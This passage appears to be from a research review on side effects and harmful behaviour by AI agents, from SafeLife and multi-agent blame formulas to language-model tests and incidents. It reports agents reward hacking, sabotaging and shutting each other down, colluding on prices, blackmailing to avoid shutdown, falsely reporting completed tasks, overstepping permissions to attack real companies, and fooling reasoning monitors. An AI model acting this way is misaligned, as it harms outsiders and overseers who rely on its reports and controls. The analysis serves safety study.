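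The amount of damage also depended on the board. Large, open boards were easier to cross without damage, while crowded ones put the green patterns in the agent's way. Burden and colleagues propose separating the difficulty of the task from the difficulty of avoiding side effects. A low side-effect score on an easy board may be weak evidence that the agent avoids side effects in general.

The green cells in SafeLife follow fixed rules and make no choices, so SafeLife can't test whether an agent is clingy or gets other agents to do damage for it. Newer tests give language models tasks closer to real work. Across 201 office tasks and 11 models, *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) found unauthorised side effects in 15.2% of all runs and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the user's goal.

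### Penalties for several agents, and for language models

Agents can also cause harm jointly that none of them would cause alone. Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, describe warehouse robots that each carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor. One robot is no trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. A central program works out a joint penalty P and divides it according to each robot's blame:

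bᵢ = ½ × (Pmax + P − Pᵢ)

Pmax is the highest possible joint penalty, and Pᵢ is the lowest that robot i could have achieved by changing only what it controls. Each robot pays a share of P in proportion to its b. (A tiny constant, omitted here, prevents division by zero.)

Suppose two robots together incur the maximum penalty of 10. The first could have reduced it to 2 by carrying a smaller shelf. Their values of b are 9 and 5, so the first robot's share of the penalty is about 6.4 and the second's is about 3.6, even though the second had no alternative.

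Rustagi and Saisubramanian tested the method in simulation and on mobile robots. The method avoids the dilemma over other people's choices because they assume that no robot's actions affect another robot's movements. If one robot could lead another to pick up a large shelf, the formula would assign the blame to the robot carrying it. The central program also needs a definition of which situations are harmful, so the method lacks the main advantage of a general impact penalty.

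Other recent methods also depend on judging whether effects are good or bad. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) combines the stepwise baseline with a penalty for negative changes only, whereas *Conservative Agency* penalized every change in ability. The agent must therefore estimate whether a change is good or bad. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapt attainable utility preservation to language-model agents. They replace the agent's abilities with scores from several overseers, and adjust the penalty's weight after each action according to whether that action did harm. This protects other people only if at least one overseer's score reflects what happens to them.

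Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found in *The Helpful Agent Problem* that a penalty for one specified harm made language-model agents less likely to do each other favours at the expense of an absent team. The penalty reduced the share of favours that were harmful from 43.9% to 24.1%, while the share of tasks with a favour fell from 77.5% to 70.5%. Harmful favours therefore fell from about 34% of tasks to 17%.

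## Language-model agents: controlled tests and reported incidents

Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein counted the favours that language-model agents did each other to an absent team's disadvantage, but a count can't show why the agents did them. An agent may fail to foresee a harm, foresee it and give it little weight, or wrongly think it has permission. The plant-room robot's formula shows which fault it has, but a language-model agent has no such formula. It is a program in which a model such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude reads about its task and writes its next action, often after writing out some reasoning. Researchers have to infer the cause of its behaviour from that reasoning, from measurements inside the model, and from what it does when they change the situation.

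Researchers can change one instruction in a controlled test and run the same situation again, but the victims are usually simulated. Reported incidents may involve harm to real people or companies, but it is often hard to tell what caused the harm because several things went wrong together.

### Feedback without further training

Pan (2026), in *Understanding Misalignment in AI Agents*, tested what happens when a language model can see how its earlier output performed. Nobody retrains the model between attempts, but the text it reads before each attempt includes the result of the last one. Pan calls the outcome in-context reward hacking if the goal and a harmful side effect both increase:

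R(w₀) < R(wₙ) and S(w₀) < S(wₙ)

Here w₀ and wₙ are the first and last states of the world, R measures the goal in the model's instructions, and S measures a harm that the user would also want to avoid.

In one experiment, GPT-4 wrote tweets about 100 news stories in the style of four news organisations, trying to make each tweet more engaging than the last. GPT-3.5 stood in for the public and chose between the new tweet and the old one, and GPT-4 based its next attempt on the winner. Engagement rose over about eleven rounds, and so did toxicity as measured by an automatic classifier. GPT-4's first tweet about a deadly crowd crush in South Korea reported the deaths and asked for prayers. By the eleventh round, the tweet blamed the leadership and warned readers that their city could be next. Toxicity remained low on average, at roughly 0.1 or below on a scale from 0 to 1.

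Telling GPT-4 that the tweets must not be toxic made the increase in toxicity smaller but didn't stop it. Among three Claude 3 models of different sizes, the increase was worse with the larger ones. Competition between four agents also raised engagement and toxicity.

A side effect can therefore grow while the model stays the same, because each round gives the model another chance to do better on its goal. The experiment is weaker evidence about ignored influence, because toxic wording is a property of the tweet, and an agent could take it into account even while disregarding its effect on readers' decisions. The original instructions gave toxicity no weight, and mentioning it only partly reduced it. Pan attributes the remaining toxicity to models' difficulty following constraints in their instructions.

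Another of Pan's experiments used 144 tasks with simulated tools such as banking software, and inserted up to three errors into each. In one task, an agent had to send $332 to John from an account that held too little. After two failed attempts, it looked up the user's other accounts and paid from one of them without asking. Working around errors like this helped agents based on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 complete more tasks, but they also tended to violate the user's implied limits more severely with each error.

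All of these models are several generations old. The experiments show one way harm can arise, but the rates would probably differ for 2026 models.

### Sharing a lake and a queue

In *Cooperate or Collapse*, Piatti and colleagues (2024) built a simulation called GovSim, in which language-model agents share a resource that regrows. In one version, the agents play fishermen who privately decide each month how much to catch from the same lake. If they catch too much, the fish die out.

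Suppose a lake holds at most 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever remains after each month's catch doubles by the next month. Five fishermen can then take 10 tonnes each every month. If one of them takes 20 tonnes one month, only 40 remain, which grow back to 80, and from then on the group can sustain only 8 tonnes each per month. He gains 10 tonnes once, while the other four each lose 2 tonnes every month.

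Piatti and colleagues found that agents used the resource more sustainably when reminded that next month's resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. The reminder was based on the question "What if everybody does this?" *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) retested this claim and suggests that without the reminder, the agents may be unable to predict the long-term consequences of their catches. If so, GovSim is an example of agents doing harm because they haven't worked out a causal link.

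But the reminder gives an agent a number that it would otherwise have to calculate, and prompts it to think about the group. Giving some agents the number alone would help separate the two effects. Overfishing also hurts the agent that does it, so even a selfish agent has a reason to hold back if it looks far enough ahead. The simulation therefore tests foresight more than concern for others. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) runs the simulation with GPT-4.1 and three other models. It records inequality separately from survival, which helps show whether one member of a surviving group is taking more than its share.

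A more severe collapse occurred in the experiments behind Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), where agents managed queues of jobs for a computer system with limited capacity. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second to get their jobs through. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

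Each agent may have ignored the delay it caused the others. Anthropic instead emphasises that copies of the same model tend to make the same choice at the same time. An agent could correctly judge that its own requests add little to the congestion and still help bring the system down, because all the others have made the same judgement.

### Agents with conflicting tasks

Anthropic also gave three copies of the same Claude model tasks that couldn't all be completed. Each copy had to convert the same server software into a different programming language, and at first none knew about the others. The researchers ran 120 episodes with each model and watched each one for four hours.

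All the models soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and they began to sabotage each other. They shut down each other's programs, disguised their own, and locked each other out. In one run, Claude Mythos Preview considered taking away the other agents' access. In its reasoning, it called this "Very aggressive, potentially harmful to real colleagues", and weighed it against the risk of an endless conflict that would make the system unusable.

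The models differed most in how the conflict ended. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled. A truce didn't always mean restraint, since in some runs a Mythos agent locked the others out first and restored their access later.

These conflicts are the best evidence in the tests that agents ignore their influence on each other. Sabotage provokes more sabotage, so an agent that treats the others' behaviour as fixed will underestimate how much an attack damages both its own task and theirs. Anthropic attributes the older models' escalation to a recurring failure to consider others' goals. The newer models had less trouble with this. Several groups of Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a speed contest between the programming languages, and one agent looked for a contest that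 would seem neutral to the others but favour its own language.

An agent that foresees how others will react can also do more harm to outsiders. In another of Anthropic's tests, between three and eight agents sold goods that they all bought at the same wholesale price. Buyers in this kind of game go to the cheapest seller, so competition should push prices down towards cost. When the agents had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately. One pointed out in the first round that a price war would hurt everyone's margin, and by the third round they had agreed on minimum prices. Without the channel, they still used the public listings to match each other's prices to the penny.

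Each seller in this game had accurately predicted how its rivals would respond to a price cut. The simulated buyers bore the loss, and the sellers' instruction to make a profit did not include the buyers' interests. Giving weight to the buyers' losses might have protected them, but a better model of other agents would not have.

Machiavelli, a set of 134 text adventure games described in Pan's dissertation, provides evidence that such a weight can work. The games reward players for reaching goals, and annotations on more than half a million scenes record the harm players do to the characters. Agents trained only to collect reward behaved less morally than agents that chose actions at random. But a language-model agent instructed to behave ethically passed up a reward for killing a character, although it recognised which action would earn it. Simple measures like this instruction reduced harm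 without much loss of performance.

Newer tests use office work. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which leading models sabotaged code, assisted fraud and mislabelled data while acting as autonomous agents. In experiments from the same line of research a year earlier, models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown. Such cases show that a model can behave this way in some situations, but not how often it happens in normal use, because researchers design the scenarios to elicit the behaviour.

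Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In about 29% of transcripts from its main set of behavioural tests, Anthropic's measurements inside Mythos Preview showed signs that the model was privately considering whether it was being tested.

### Incidents during a developer's own work

Developers also report what their models do in real use, often in a system card, which is published with a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reported that Mythos 5 occasionally takes reckless or destructive actions to reach a user's goal, somewhat more often than Opus 4.8. During early use inside the company, Mythos 5 sometimes interpreted users' permissions too broadly. In a smaller case, Claude risked disrupting a meeting when its stored notes contained a solution it hadn't checked.

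The same *System Card* describes agents that ended each other's jobs. Anthropic had given several Mythos 5 agents mathematical problems to solve, and had accidentally started some of them in the same folder, with shared files and shared limits on their use of a service. Many of the agents shut down those they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some started decoy programs, and some wrote scripts to keep removing the other agents. Anthropic had observed this kind of conflict only once.

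This incident resembles the thought experiment about a colleague's processors, because an agent could get more of a shared resource by ending another's work, and did so. But the victims were copies of the same model and were attacking too, so an agent may have been defending its own task as well as taking resources. Some agents also mistakenly thought that an automatic filter was ending their programs because of certain words in their reasoning.

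In its April 2026 system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. Its automatic monitoring found attempts to get round restrictions in fewer than one in 10,000 of the model's responses. Most of these attempts harmed nobody, and many failed, but the model was used so heavily that rare behaviour still produced dozens of serious cases. Anthropic advised outside users not to deploy it where a reckless action could do harm that is hard to reverse.

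The model was most likely to get around a restriction when it lacked the access its task required, or when a fault or outage stopped it. Pan had found the same pattern with simulated errors and much older models, which makes it less likely that the pattern occurs only in artificial tasks.

Anthropic tested Mythos Preview for 24 hours before allowing its wider use as an agent inside the company. The tests didn't reveal the most worrying behaviour, which appeared only later, when the company monitored longer and more varied work. Even if an agent isn't trying to hide its faults, this is a problem for Hubinger's argument that developers can find and correct them in training.

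People who rely on an agent's own account may miss incidents. *Agents of Chaos* describes three weeks in February 2026 during which researchers tried to provoke failures in agents running in a live laboratory setting. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report.

### Harm to outside companies

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had got into real companies' systems during cybersecurity exercises. It later found a fourth, from January. In each exercise, a model had to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The model was told it had no internet access, but a set-up mistake had left it connected. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe.

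In one incident, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloading users' data in bulk and deleting records. In another, Mythos 5 published malicious software, which 15 outside systems installed, and then entered a real security company's database. An internal research model broke into third parties' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real.

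The best-known incident of that month was an attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack.

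OpenAI had given the agents a cybersecurity test in which some tasks turned out to be impossible. The agents with those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. METR judged that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked, and less to steal answers. They expected the scorer to check how they had obtained their results. METR understands that OpenAI had never put this check in place, so the agents could have got a false pass without attacking Hugging Face.

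METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 transcripts. They relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and they describe these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing else important to the conclusions was removed without a note. OpenAI published its own report, which METR hadn't seen beforehand and didn't try to confirm.

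In all these cases, the gain looks tiny to a person while the harm doesn't, so they resemble the trade in Collman's thought experiment. But nobody has measured the gain and harm by the models' own standards, as researchers could in Craft World from the agents' scores. Training may have given a language model a very strong tendency to complete its task, in which case passing a test isn't a small gain by the model's standards.

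The incidents are also weak evidence of how developers compare. Much of the detailed evidence comes from Anthropic because Anthropic published it, and companies that look less closely or publish less will appear to have fewer problems. The models in the cybersecurity exercises ran without the usual safeguards against cyberattacks. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, but it raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the disclosures.

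### Missing link, low weight or misread permission

An incident can become a test if investigators return to a point in the transcript, change the evidence in front of the model, and let it continue. Anthropic did this for three of its incidents:

| Model | What the researchers changed | What the model did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 4.7 | Added clues that nobody had authorised the attack | Went ahead much less often |
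| Mythos 5 | Made it clearer that the systems were real | Acknowledged possible harm more often, but still attacked |
| Mythos 5 | Gave it unambiguous evidence that the systems were real | Stopped |
| Internal research model | Let it continue again from earlier points | Usually kept attacking, although it had stopped in the original run |

Opus 4.7 fits the explanation of misread permission best. It identified its target as a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It also responded to the added clues, which an agent that didn't care about permission would have had little reason to do. Still, it almost never checked its assumption before acting, which Anthropic calls recklessness. A check would have taken little effort, and a whole company's records were at risk.

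Mythos 5's behavior is harder to explain. It repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took this as a sincere mistake but later found reasons to doubt that. When fresh copies of Mythos 5 were shown the same pieces of evidence one at a time, without the rest of the task, they were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. During the incident, when the model saw signs that it was on the real internet, it sometimes noted that its next step would work either way. It seems to have considered whether anyone was really there mainly to judge whether its plan would succeed.

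Anthropic describes this as biased reasoning, meaning that the model interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. An expected-utility calculation shows why this is serious. Suppose an agent gains 1 point by attacking and loses 10,000 if the victim is real. It should attack only if it puts the chance of a real victim below one in 10,000. A fair reading of the evidence might give 50%, which rules out the attack. But if wanting to finish the task pushes the estimate down to one in a million, the agent attacks, and it would still attack if the penalty were ten times larger.

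A heavier penalty is useless here, as it was for the LCDT robot in the plant room, but the remedy is different. The fresh copies showed that the model already has the knowledge it needs, so a separate copy with no stake in the task might judge more reliably. That copy would need to see the evidence without the agent's arguments. In Anthropic's tests, new monitors that read a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning convinced them that the systems were simulated.

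Later models did better in a simulated version of this incident. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took such actions about 30% of the time. The newer models did so only after claiming, correctly in this case, that the environment was simulated, so it is unclear how many of those actions they would have taken against a real company.

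In the Hugging Face incident, some agents recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. METR also found evidence that they understood how their actions affected one another. An agent believed that the scorer would disqualify it for having seen a certain piece of information, and some agents warned newcomers not to look. A warning works only by changing what another agent decides, so an agent that ignored agent-mediated effects would have no reason to give one. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

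These agents were therefore taking account of other agents, but apparently not of the company they attacked. This suggests that they gave little weight to outsiders' interests, more than that they failed to recognize how their actions affected the company. Pressure from other agents may also have played a part, since each newcomer found a large project already under way. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that such pressure may explain why there is no evidence so far that any agent tried to report or stop the attack. An agent with moderate concern for outsiders might behave well alone and still go along with several hundred others. Running the same agents with and without their peers' messages would help to tell these explanations apart.

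Measurements inside the models are also evidence against simple ignorance as the explanation. Anthropic found signs that both Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 recognised some of their actions as transgressions while carrying them out. This evidence is limited because a model could recognise that an action is forbidden without foreseeing whom it will harm, such as a company that will lose its records.

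The agents' failure to consider their influence on each other is still a plausible cause of some of the conflicts, especially the older models' endless sabotage and the overfishing in GovSim. A language model's general knowledge that people react to what is done to them can fail to affect its choice of action. Anthropic makes a similar point about trust, reporting that all the models it tested understood in the abstract that sources of information have their own incentives but were not disposed to act on this without prompting. Giving an agent with this fault more facts about other people would help little, though reminding it when it chooses an action might help a lot.
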